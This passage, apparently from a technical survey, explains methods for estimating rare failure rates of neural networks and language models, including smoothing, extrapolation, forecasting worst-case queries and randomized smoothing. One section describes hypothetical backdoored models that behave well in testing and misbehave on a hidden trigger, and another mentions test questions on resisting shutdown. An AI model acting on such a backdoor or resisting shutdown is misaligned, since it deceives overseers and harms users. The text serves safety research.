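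The method is less useful for longer answers. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. A tester can sample the reasoning and then read the probability of a wrong final answer. This is still valid conditioning, with Y as the question and the reasoning together, but it barely reduces the number of samples needed if the reasoning already determines the answer. For a harmful reply of several hundred tokens, there is usually no single token whose probability gives the failure rate, and adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies is impossible in practice. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, a method for estimating the probability of very rare outputs, instead splits the numbers computed inside the network into two parts and recombines them.

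## Replacing the pass/fail indicator with a smooth approximation

Preintegration usually takes several runs of the model per line, because the tester has to find where the line crosses the failure boundary. A cheaper way to remove the jump is to run the model once per perturbation, as in direct sampling, and put the score through a steep S-shaped curve instead of recording a 0 or a 1. The usual curves are the sigmoid and the normal curve:

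1/(1 + exp(−s/τ)) and Φ(s/τ)

Both curves rise from 0 to 1 as the score s increases, and both equal one half at s = 0. A smaller width τ makes them steeper, and as τ shrinks toward zero, they approach the failure indicator.

The main benefit is a gradient. If θ is a weight in a network or a dimension of a mechanical part, the derivative of one sample's result under the normal curve is

φ(s/τ)/τ × ∂s/∂θ

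where φ is the standard normal density. Backpropagation supplies ∂s/∂θ, so the tester needs no root-finding and no choice of direction. An optimizer can use this gradient to improve a design or train a network, and a sampler can use the gradient with respect to the input to move toward failures.

A smooth approximation biases the estimate because its average differs from p. Drawing more samples measures that average more precisely but does not remove the bias. Conditioning avoids this problem because it changes how the tester computes p without changing p itself.

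### The size of the bias

In the worked example, a standard normal variable z causes failure when it reaches 3. Replacing the jump with Φ((z − 3)/τ) gives an average of exactly

Φ(−3/√(1 + τ²))

To see why, let e be a second standard normal variable, independent of z. Then, for a given z, Φ((z − 3)/τ) is the probability that z + τe reaches 3. The smooth approximation therefore gives the exact failure rate of a different system, whose score has extra noise of standard deviation τ. The sum z + τe has variance 1 + τ², which gives the formula.

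| Width τ | Smoothed rate, boundary at 3 | Too high by a factor of | Smoothed rate, boundary at 4.75 | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.00135 | 1 | 0.0000010 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00142 | 1.05 | 0.0000011 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.00163 | 1.21 | 0.0000016 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.00365 | 2.7 | 0.0000108 | 10.6 |

The same smoothing width overestimates the failure rate by a larger percentage when failures are rarer, because the normal density falls proportionally faster farther out and the extra noise moves more near misses over the boundary than failures back. A sigmoid with τ = 0.1 is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.18, which overestimates the failure rate by 17% when the boundary is at 3.

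Narrowing the curve reduces the bias but brings back the original problems. With the boundary at 3 and τ = 0.1, a typical sample with z = 0 has a derivative of around 10^(−195), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Nearly all the gradient comes from samples within about two widths of the boundary. With the boundary at 3, that is one sample in 44 at τ = 0.5 and one in 535 at τ = 0.1. With the boundary at 4.75 and τ = 0.1, it is one in 430,000. Smoothing also does little to reduce the variance. With the boundary at 3 and τ = 0.1, a 10% sampling error still takes about 58,000 runs, compared with 74,000 for direct sampling.

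The width also has to suit the scale of the score. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten changes none of its answers, but in the example with τ = 0.5 it would lower the smoothed rate from 0.00365 to 0.00137. An optimizer that minimizes a smoothed failure rate can therefore reduce it by scaling up the logits, without preventing any failures.

### Removing the bias by reweighting

A tester can keep the gradient and still recover p by using the smooth curve only to decide where to sample. Let P_τ be the smoothed failure rate, and let r be the original perturbation density q multiplied by the curve and rescaled to have a total probability of 1:

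r(x) = q(x) Φ(s(x)/τ)/P_τ

Samples from r lie mostly in or near the failure region, and p follows from them exactly:

p = P_τ × average over r of 1[s(x) ≥ 0]/Φ(s(x)/τ)

Passing samples have a weight of zero. The curve is at least one half wherever the model fails, so failing samples have weights between 1 and 2, and no single sample can dominate the result. In the example with τ = 0.5, the average weight is 0.37, which corrects 0.00365 to 0.00135. About 310 independent draws from r are enough to estimate that correction to within 10%.

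The tester still needs P_τ and a way to draw from r. The gradient-based versions of splitting provide both by starting with a very wide curve, narrowing it in stages, and estimating the ratio between successive smoothed rates.

### Sampling failures of simulated control systems

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used a smooth approximation to find varied examples of failure in simulated control systems. A simulation turns a sequence of random disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, into a trajectory. Let Δ be the trajectory's distance to failure, which is zero if it fails. The sampler favors trajectories with a high value of

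log N(Δ | 0, ε) + log p(trajectory)

where N(Δ | 0, ε) is a normal density with mean 0 and variance ε, and p(trajectory) is the trajectory's original probability density. Without smoothing, the first term would be minus infinity for every safe trajectory and would give no hint of how to reach a failure. Values of ε between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well.

They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with gradients computed through the whole simulation, and ran 10 to 30 separate chains per problem to cover different kinds of failure. The table shows the share of sampled trajectories that failed. Particle Gibbs is a sampler that doesn't use gradients.

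| System | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Particle Gibbs | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced by a neural network | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander with noisy sensors | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

Delecki and colleagues report that their method found failures 5 to 10 times faster than the alternatives. Their sample counts and total running times imply a larger speedup over direct sampling, about 30-fold for the pendulum. The method also found pendulum failures in both directions and collisions in which the pedestrian walked into a stopped car.

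This bias is easy to remove by discarding the near misses. The normal density has the same value for every failing trajectory, so the remaining failures are in their correct proportions, as long as the chains have explored every failure region. These proportions indicate which failures are most likely, but not how often the system fails. The 98% isn't that rate either, because it describes the sampler. Estimating p would take a further step, such as the staged narrowing described above.

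### Differentiating programs with branches

A pass/fail test is a simple case of a program that branches. Automatic differentiation, the general technique behind backpropagation, follows only the branch that the program took, so it misses the effect of switching to the other one. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023), in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, smooth a whole program P by averaging its output over Gaussian noise in its inputs:

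P̃(x) = E[P(X)], where X is normal with mean x and covariance Σ

Suppose a program computes y = 3x + 1 and returns 1 if y < 0 and 0 otherwise. At x = 0 it returns 0 and its derivative is 0. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to x gives y a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The program then returns 1 with probability Φ(−1/0.3), or about 0.0004, and the derivative of that probability with respect to x is about −0.015. Because this derivative is negative, an optimizer can make an output of 1 less likely by increasing x.

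If P is a failure indicator and the Gaussian is the tester's own perturbation distribution, the smoothed program equals the failure rate exactly. It is hard to compute because each branch can double the number of paths through the program. To limit this growth, a technique called smooth interpretation tracks a limited number of paths, treats every variable as Gaussian, and merges similar paths. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger combined it with automatic differentiation and found that merging could make the gradient jump or have the wrong sign.

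Their alternative runs the program on random inputs. If w_k is the probability of path k and Y_k is its output, the derivative of the smoothed program is

Σ_k w_k ∂E[Y_k]/∂x + Σ_k E[Y_k] ∂w_k/∂x

Ordinary automatic differentiation approximates the first sum. For the second, the method estimates how densely the samples cluster around each branching point and how fast the branch condition changes there. Earlier methods based on conditioning can give unbiased gradients, but someone has to work out which variables to condition on for each problem.

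The sampling method was competitive with the alternatives on all four optimization problems, and it converged fastest by a wide margin on the one with the most dimensions. But it would work poorly for very rare failures, because few or no samples would land near the branching point.

### Choosing designs that rarely fail

*Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* addresses much rarer failures. A memory chip contains millions of cells, so each cell may fail with a probability of only about 10^(−6) to 10^(−8). Each test of a design is expensive, so the method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested design and gives an uncertainty for the prediction. A design x with manufacturing error u fails if its result exceeds a limit c. With a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the estimated failure rate is

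(1/N) Σ_i (q(u_i)/r(u_i)) Φ((μ(x + u_i) − c)/σ(x + u_i))

where q is the density of the real manufacturing errors and r that of the wider noise used for sampling. The width of the curve is now the model's own uncertainty, which shrinks near designs that the engineer has tested. The average is therefore the failure rate the engineer should expect given the tests so far, provided the statistical model is right. A second version of the method draws one plausible function from the model and smooths its failures with a fixed width, which introduces the usual bias.

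Both versions use the smooth curve only to search. The researchers judged recommended designs using the real function and the hard pass/fail indicator, with importance weights and about a million evenly spread points. The best version came first or joint first on 10 of 12 test problems.

Those problems had 2 to 16 inputs. The approach would not work for images, because widening the noise in every coordinate makes the weights far too variable in high dimensions.

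### Training networks to fail less often

Training needs a gradient for every weight in the network, so it depends on a smooth substitute for the failure indicator. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, start from the probability that a network mislabels a random perturbation of a random input. They replace the indicator with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and minimize

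average over inputs and perturbations of −ln(probability given to the right label)

When the network fails, some wrong label is at least as probable as the right one, so the right label has probability at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the average loss by ln 2 therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is loose. For example, if the average loss is 0.1, we can conclude only that the failure rate is at most about 14%.

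The method adds fresh noise to every training image. One perturbation per image is enough because errors average out over a large dataset. Training therefore takes no longer than usual. Unlike randomized smoothing, the method does not average over noise when the finished network is in use. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Training | No noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.1 | PGD attack up to 0.03 |
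|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Noise up to 0.03 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Noise training beat adversarial training by about four percentage points when the training noise matched the test noise, and adversarial training took about six times as long. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but their failure rates exclude images that the network mislabels without noise.

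An average loss can hide a few fragile images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead set a tolerance ρ and try to minimize the share of inputs whose failure rate exceeds it. That objective has one jump inside another, so they replace it with the conditional value at risk, the average loss ℓ over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations:

minimum over α of α + E[max(ℓ − α, 0)]/ρ

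For each image, the algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts α until about a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it, and updates the network using only those losses. On CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 8/255, 88.6% of test images had a failure rate of at most 1%, compared with 79.2% for standard training and 82.9% for the next-best method. Clean accuracy was 93.8%, over nine points higher than with PGD training. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 0.71%, below the 1.25% for standard training, so a network can withstand nearly all random perturbations and still fail on some small perturbation of almost every image.

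The method becomes impractical for very small tolerances. If ρ is one in a million, the worst fraction ρ of a million perturbations is a single sample, so the algorithm would need at least a million perturbations for each image at every update.

More recent methods use adversarial searches to find failures that random noise misses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced AT-PR, the hybrid method in the PRBench comparison, in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*. They report that AT-PR led to lower failure rates across 38 models than training against worst-case attacks.

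Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, combine adversarial examples with reweighting. Their method, PAT, draws perturbed images from a density proportional to

exp(c₂ℓ(x) − c₁|x − x₀|²)

which favors images that have a high loss ℓ and lie close to the original x₀. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the two. Weighting each sample by exp(−c₂ℓ) cancels the preference for high losses and restores the original Gaussian noise.

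They derive the method from a lower bound on the probability of passing, which they write in terms of the divergence between two distributions. Substituting the definitions cancels the divergence and leaves a simpler statement:

p ≤ (average loss under noise)/(smallest loss on any failing input)

The theory therefore gives the same average loss that Wang and colleagues minimized in 2019. The paper also proves that its gradient converges to the gradient of that average with full weights and many samples per image.

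The working algorithm is different. It draws only one perturbation per image and compares weights across images, so full weights would nearly eliminate the hardest images from training. The researchers therefore replace c₂ in the weights with 0.001. An image with a loss of 5 then counts only 0.5% less than one with a loss of 0, which makes the method close to ordinary adversarial training with a different way of generating examples. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

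| Training | Clean accuracy | Failure rate, noise scale 0.1 | Failure rate, noise scale 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 50.2% | 83.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.0% | 4.7% | 23.0% | 45.8% |
| AT-PR | 80.3% | 4.8% | 21.8% | 40.6% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 4.5% | 19.4% | 32.5% |

PAT had the lowest failure rate in all 16 comparisons, which covered two networks, two datasets and four noise scales. The gains were small at the lowest noise scale, and PAT protected much less against deliberate attacks than PGD training did.

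How much the weights contribute is unclear. Removing them raised the failure rate from 32.9% to 36.0% for a larger network on CIFAR-100 at the highest noise scale, but made almost no difference for ResNet-18 on the same dataset. A three-point effect is surprisingly large for weights that are nearly equal, and some of it may be chance, since the published results don't include the spread across repeated training runs.

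## Extrapolating from samples that do not fail

Unlike splitting, importance sampling and preintegration, extrapolation does not need to reach the failure region. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs and, even if none of them fail, can use the model's scores or activations to estimate how much probability lies in that region.

### Why estimate a probability without finding a failure

Supporters of this approach argue that finding a failing input can be much harder than estimating how common such inputs are. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that misbehaves only when the hash of its input equals one particular value. A hash function scrambles any input into a fixed-length string of bits in a way that nobody knows how to reverse, so if the hash has 256 bits, no feasible search will find a failing input.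 But hash functions spread their outputs almost evenly, so anyone who can see how the model works can estimate the probability of misbehavior at 2^(−256), or about 10^(−77).

The example matters in practice because a model could behave well in testing and badly later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Adversarial training can't remove this behavior unless someone finds an input that triggers it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore looks for estimates that don't depend on running the model on particular inputs. If such an estimate had a gradient, developers could train the model to reduce it without seeing a failure.

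The hash estimate depends on the assumption that the trigger is unrelated to the inputs people are likely to send. A saboteur could hash a common greeting and build the result into the model. The model would then fail whenever a user sent that greeting, but the estimate would still be 2^(−256). Extrapolation always needs some assumption of this kind, because the samples contain no failures.

### Fitting a normal curve to the scores

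An early form of extrapolation for image classifiers assumes that confidence scores follow a normal distribution. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) run a network on about a thousand randomly perturbed copies of an image and record its highest confidence in any wrong label for each copy. They count a failure only when this confidence exceeds a threshold such as 60%, because a system can warn its operator when its confidence is low.

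If the recorded values are normally distributed, their mean and standard deviation determine how often they exceed the threshold. In one example, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation was 0.059, so the threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. This gives a failure rate of 4%.

Most images do not produce normally distributed values. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 13% did. RoMA then applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value x with

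(x^λ − 1)/λ

and chooses λ to make the results as close to normal as possible. If the transformed values still fail a test of normality, RoMA gives no answer. It returned an answer for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another.

The normality test can only check the range that the samples cover, though Levy and Katz treat it as a guarantee that the estimate is sound. Among 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, one or two typically land more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and usually none land beyond 4. Levy and Katz cite an aviation requirement that the most serious failures have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. On a normal curve, that probability corresponds to 6 standard deviations, where the test has no data. They measured average failure rates ranging from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. Direct sampling can measure rates that high, so the experiments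 provide little evidence about how well extrapolation works for much rarer failures.

### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested extrapolation on much rarer events, in a setting where they could check the answers. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words and Spanish words. Each distribution draws the tokens of an input independently. The models always output the token with the highest logit, and they fail when that token is a particular target token, which stands in for a harmful output.

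The target tokens had probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Wu and Hilton measured these by running each model on 2^32 (4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. Even with that many samples, a token with a probability of 10^(−9) appears only about four times, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%.

Each estimation method could use only 2^16, or 65,536, runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling has about an even chance of finding a token with a probability of 10^(−5), and a one-in-15,000 chance of finding one with a probability of 10^(−9).

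The simplest method they tried, Gaussian Logit Difference, is close to RoMA. It records the target token's logit minus the highest logit for each input, then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these differences. If the differences are normally distributed, the target comes out on top with probability

p ≈ Φ(μ/σ)

Suppose the target's logit is 12 below the highest on average, with a standard deviation of 2. It has to rise by 6 standard deviations to match the highest, so the estimated probability is 10^(−9). With 65,536 samples, random error in the mean and standard deviation changes this estimate by only about 10%. The shape of the distribution matters much more. If the tail were as wide as that of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2.2, the true probability would be 25 times higher.

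### Recombining activations

The other extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, does not assume a normal curve. It uses the activation just before the model's last step, which multiplies the activation by a matrix to produce the logits. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record this activation for each one.
2. Whiten the activations, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
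3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the target token's logit the highest, and let d be its direction.
4. Split each activation into a number a_i, its component along d, and a vector b_i, which contains everything else.
5. Combine every a_i with every b_j, and report the fraction of the n² combinations in which the target token has the highest logit.

From 65,536 runs, this produces 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the samples Wu and Hilton used to measure the true probabilities. A program doesn't have to check them one by one, because the logits are linear in the activation. For a given b_j, the target has a higher logit than any one other token when a is on one side of some threshold. It has the highest logit of all when a is in a single interval, I_j, which may be empty. After sorting the a_i, the program can quickly count how many fall in each interval.

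Counting this way also reveals a connection to preintegration. Let F(I) be the fraction of the sampled a_i that fall in an interval I. The estimate is then

p ≈ (1/n) Σ_j F(I_j)

For each sampled b_j, the method integrates out the component along d and gets a probability instead of a pass or fail. As in line sampling, d points to the nearest failure point in the whitened activations. The equivalence to line sampling follows from the formula, but Wu and Hilton do not report it.

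With Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, the component along a line is independent of the rest, so preintegration is unbiased. Whitening guarantees only that the components are uncorrelated. They can still depend on each other, and then the method can go wrong because some of the recombined activations could never occur.

For example, suppose a model fails when a is above 3 and another component, b, is between −1 and 1. On 1% of inputs, both components are large, each equal to 4 or −4 with independent random signs. On all other inputs, both are close to zero. The components are uncorrelated, and the model never fails, because b is always out of range when a is large. But recombination pairs large values of a with small values of b from other inputs, so the estimated failure rate is about 0.5%. Other kinds of dependence can make the estimate too low.

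A second difference is that preintegration uses the exact normal distribution along the line, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses only the values of a that it has sampled. In the worked example with a flat boundary 3 standard deviations away, preintegration gets the exact answer from one line. If a tester applied the recombination method to the same noise, every interval would be the same, and the estimate would be the fraction of samples with a above 3, which is the same as direct sampling. Recombination helps only when the position of the boundary along d varies with b, so that a large but not extreme a can cause a failure when paired with the right b.

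Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling outperformed both kinds of extrapolation, and that all these methods outperformed direct sampling. The two importance-sampling methods search for inputs that favor the target token. The accuracy of Quadratic Logit Decomposition plateaued, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the independence assumption.

This ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned zero. Their measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which a tester with a real model doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates and fixed a bug in the code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition,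 which then had a lower average error than both importance-sampling methods for all three model sizes.

### Splitting inside the network

Parulekar and Liu also introduced their own method, which applies splitting to activations. Splitting needs small random changes, and it isn't obvious what a small change to text would be. An activation is a list of numbers, so the algorithm can change it slightly and compute the new logits without running the rest of the model.

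Parulekar and Liu's algorithm uses 2,000 samples and raises the level in stages until the target token has the highest logit. Deciding which moves to accept requires a probability density for activations, and no one has a formula for the real one. They therefore whiten 65,536 recorded activations and model each coordinate as an independent Student-t variable, whose distribution looks like a normal curve but has heavier tails.

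After each level, every sample makes 900 Langevin moves. These moves use the gradient of the fitted density, which pushes samples toward typical activations rather than toward the target token. Samples move closer to the target only because the levels rise.

The table shows the average loss (lower is better) over the eight input distributions. The first two columns use a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, and the last two use one that penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates.

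| Model | Recombination, balanced loss | Splitting, balanced loss | Recombination, underestimates penalized | Splitting, underestimates penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Under the balanced loss, splitting clearly beats recombination for the one- and four-layer models and is about level with it for the two-layer model. Under the other loss, recombination does better in every case because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with too few reference samples, splitting no longer beat recombination consistently under the balanced loss, but it still did better for the rarest of the remaining tokens.

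Both methods make large errors. A method would get a balanced loss of 67 if every estimate were too high by a factor of about 1,300, and a loss of 17 if every estimate were too high by a factor of about 110. A few very poor estimates can dominate these average losses, but the errors are far larger than the 10% relative error used to compare methods in the worked example.

Splitting also takes much more computation. For the two-layer model, one estimate took about 400 seconds, compared with just over one second for recombination. Judging by the published operation counts, the splitting estimate required as much arithmetic as about 7.6 million ordinary runs of the model. Estimates for 256 tokens would require the equivalent of about 2 billion runs, nearly half the number that Wu and Hilton used to measure the true probabilities. Each direct sample also provides information about every token,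 so a tester who wants all 256 probabilities for this benchmark would do better to use the same computation for direct sampling. Splitting makes more sense for a single very rare output, or for a larger model in which the last step is a small part of each run.

### When the fitted density is wrong

Splitting estimates the probability of the target token under the fitted density, which may differ from its probability under real inputs. More samples or more moves do not correct this difference, which can be very large in the tail. For example, a standard normal variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while a Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom, the setting Parulekar and Liu used, exceeds 6 about once in 1,100.

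To see how much the choice matters, they varied the degrees of freedom, with lower values giving heavier tails. They used 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. For hexadecimal inputs, the results were:

| Fitted density | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
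| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

The choice made much less difference for the other two distributions. Each percentage comes from only 12 tokens, so 8% is one token. The heavier-tailed densities are also wider if the scale stays at 1, as it does in the published algorithm. The whitened activations have a variance of 1, but the Student-t density has a variance of 1.67 with 5 degrees of freedom and a variance of 3 with 3 degrees of freedom. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra width instead of the shape of the tail.

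The fitted density also treats the coordinates as independent, so the method makes a similar assumption to recombination. Replacing this density with one in which extreme values tend to occur together corrected the one bad estimate that remained with 5 degrees of freedom. Parulekar and Liu found little sign that the samples were moving too slowly, so a poorly fitting density is the more likely cause of the large underestimates.

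Even a density that fits the recorded activations well may include activations that no text can produce. Splitting could then assign probability to failures that never happen. Parulekar and Liu tested only models with up to four layers, and the same density may or may not suit a modern language model.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across queries instead of activations in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model that samples its replies may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. The researchers call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. Sampling one reply per query may reveal no failures, even though some queries are much more likely than others to produce one. The researchers therefore use the highest elicitation probabilities among the test queries to forecast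 the highest one among a much larger number of queries in deployment.

A tester can estimate an elicitation probability by sampling many replies. When the behavior is a particular sentence, the model's token probabilities give the answer in a single run, which is a form of conditioning. Each probability p becomes a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score increases with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The forecast assumes that for high scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

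ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect such a line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail has this form. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then set S to 1/n and forecast the highest score among n queries as −(ln n + b)/a.

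In terms of the original probabilities, the straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line puts the highest elicitation probability at one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The factor is then 1.5, because the exponent goes from −6 to −4, and the forecasts are:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
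|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

Once users had sent 100,000 queries to a model that looked safe in a test of 1,000, one of those queries would make it fail about one time in 60.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The other is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of n queries once:

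1 − Π_i (1 − p_i)

The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance and measured the probability that several Claude models would reply with a specific harmful sentence. Because that probability was usually tiny, they calculated the share of queries above a threshold from the probability of one keyword in the sentence, given the words before it. A second set of tests used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. In these tests, the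 unwanted behavior was choosing the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown.

For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, much as RoMA does. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
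| Harmful sentence: highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful keyword: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful sentence: chance of at least one | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answer: highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answer: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line was more accurate for every quantity in the table. The normal curve also underestimated the highest probability of a harmful sentence 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. These results are evidence against fitting one curve to all the scores, because most scores come from the middle of the distribution and contain little information about its tail.

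An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but about 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The others must have been wrong by more than a factor of 100 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with test sets of 100 queries to 1.3 with test sets of 1,000.

The probability of one exact sentence is only a rough measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in each reply. The average error in the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would also be the worst in deployment gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.

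In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each query. They randomly split 7,725 queries into a test set (30%) and a set standing in for deployment (70%), and results from the test set reliably predicted the highest risks in the deployment set. This prediction was fairly easy because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large. The queries were also paraphrases of 309 original requests, 25 for each, so nearly every request in the deployment set had a paraphrase in the test set.

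### Why the forecasts go wrong

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a line fitted to only ten scores has a slope error of about 30% at best. In the example above, an error of that size changes the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.017 to anything between 0.005 and 0.04.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates this random error from errors caused by the shape of the tail. With ten scores, the random error makes the forecast too high on average, which fits the tendency Jones and colleagues observed. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If the highest scores rise more steeply than the line, the forecast is too low.

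The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works much better than any other. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment with 100,000 queries would have about ten. If the test set has none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them does not reflect the trick.

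Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real data too. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 others was about 60 times too low.

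Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they do not account for attackers who change tactics after seeing what works. Their deployments were at most a few thousand times larger than the test sets. A widely used model may answer billions of queries, and there is no direct evidence that the line stays straight that far.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make its failures easier to predict, rather than improving the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest risk scores in the larger one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could also become more predictable by failing more often, so they block any update that would raise an input's risk score.

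They tried this on a game in which a language model must not reveal a password. The squared forecast error on new inputs fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced risk. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The training inputs must include some of the rare, risky kinds, so the method may not help with a kind that nobody has collected.

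## Randomized smoothing: averaging over noise to certify a prediction

A model that rarely fails under random noise can still fail when someone searches for a failure, as the attacks on Robey and colleagues' networks showed. Adversarial training helps against such attacks but gives no guarantee, and stronger attacks have defeated many defenses that once looked sound. Formal verification gives a guarantee, but exact methods become impractical on large networks.

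Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the deployed model. A developer uses the original, complicated network, called the base classifier, to build a second one, called the smoothed classifier. The developer then deploys the smoothed classifier and proves the result for it instead of the base classifier, because that proof is short.

### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

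Let f be the base classifier, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ on every pixel. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give under that noise:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + noise) = c)

In practice, the system makes many noisy copies of the input, runs f on each and takes a vote. Two nearby inputs produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their vote shares must be similar, even if f itself changes its answer abruptly between them.

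Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every change to the input that is shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ^(−1)(p_A) − Φ^(−1)(p_B))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and R is the certified radius. The function Φ^(−1) reverses Φ. For example, Φ^(−1)(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with probability 0.99. With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

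R = σΦ^(−1)(p_A)

Most researchers use this simpler version even when there are many labels, by treating all labels except the top one as a single alternative. This can only make the reported radius smaller.

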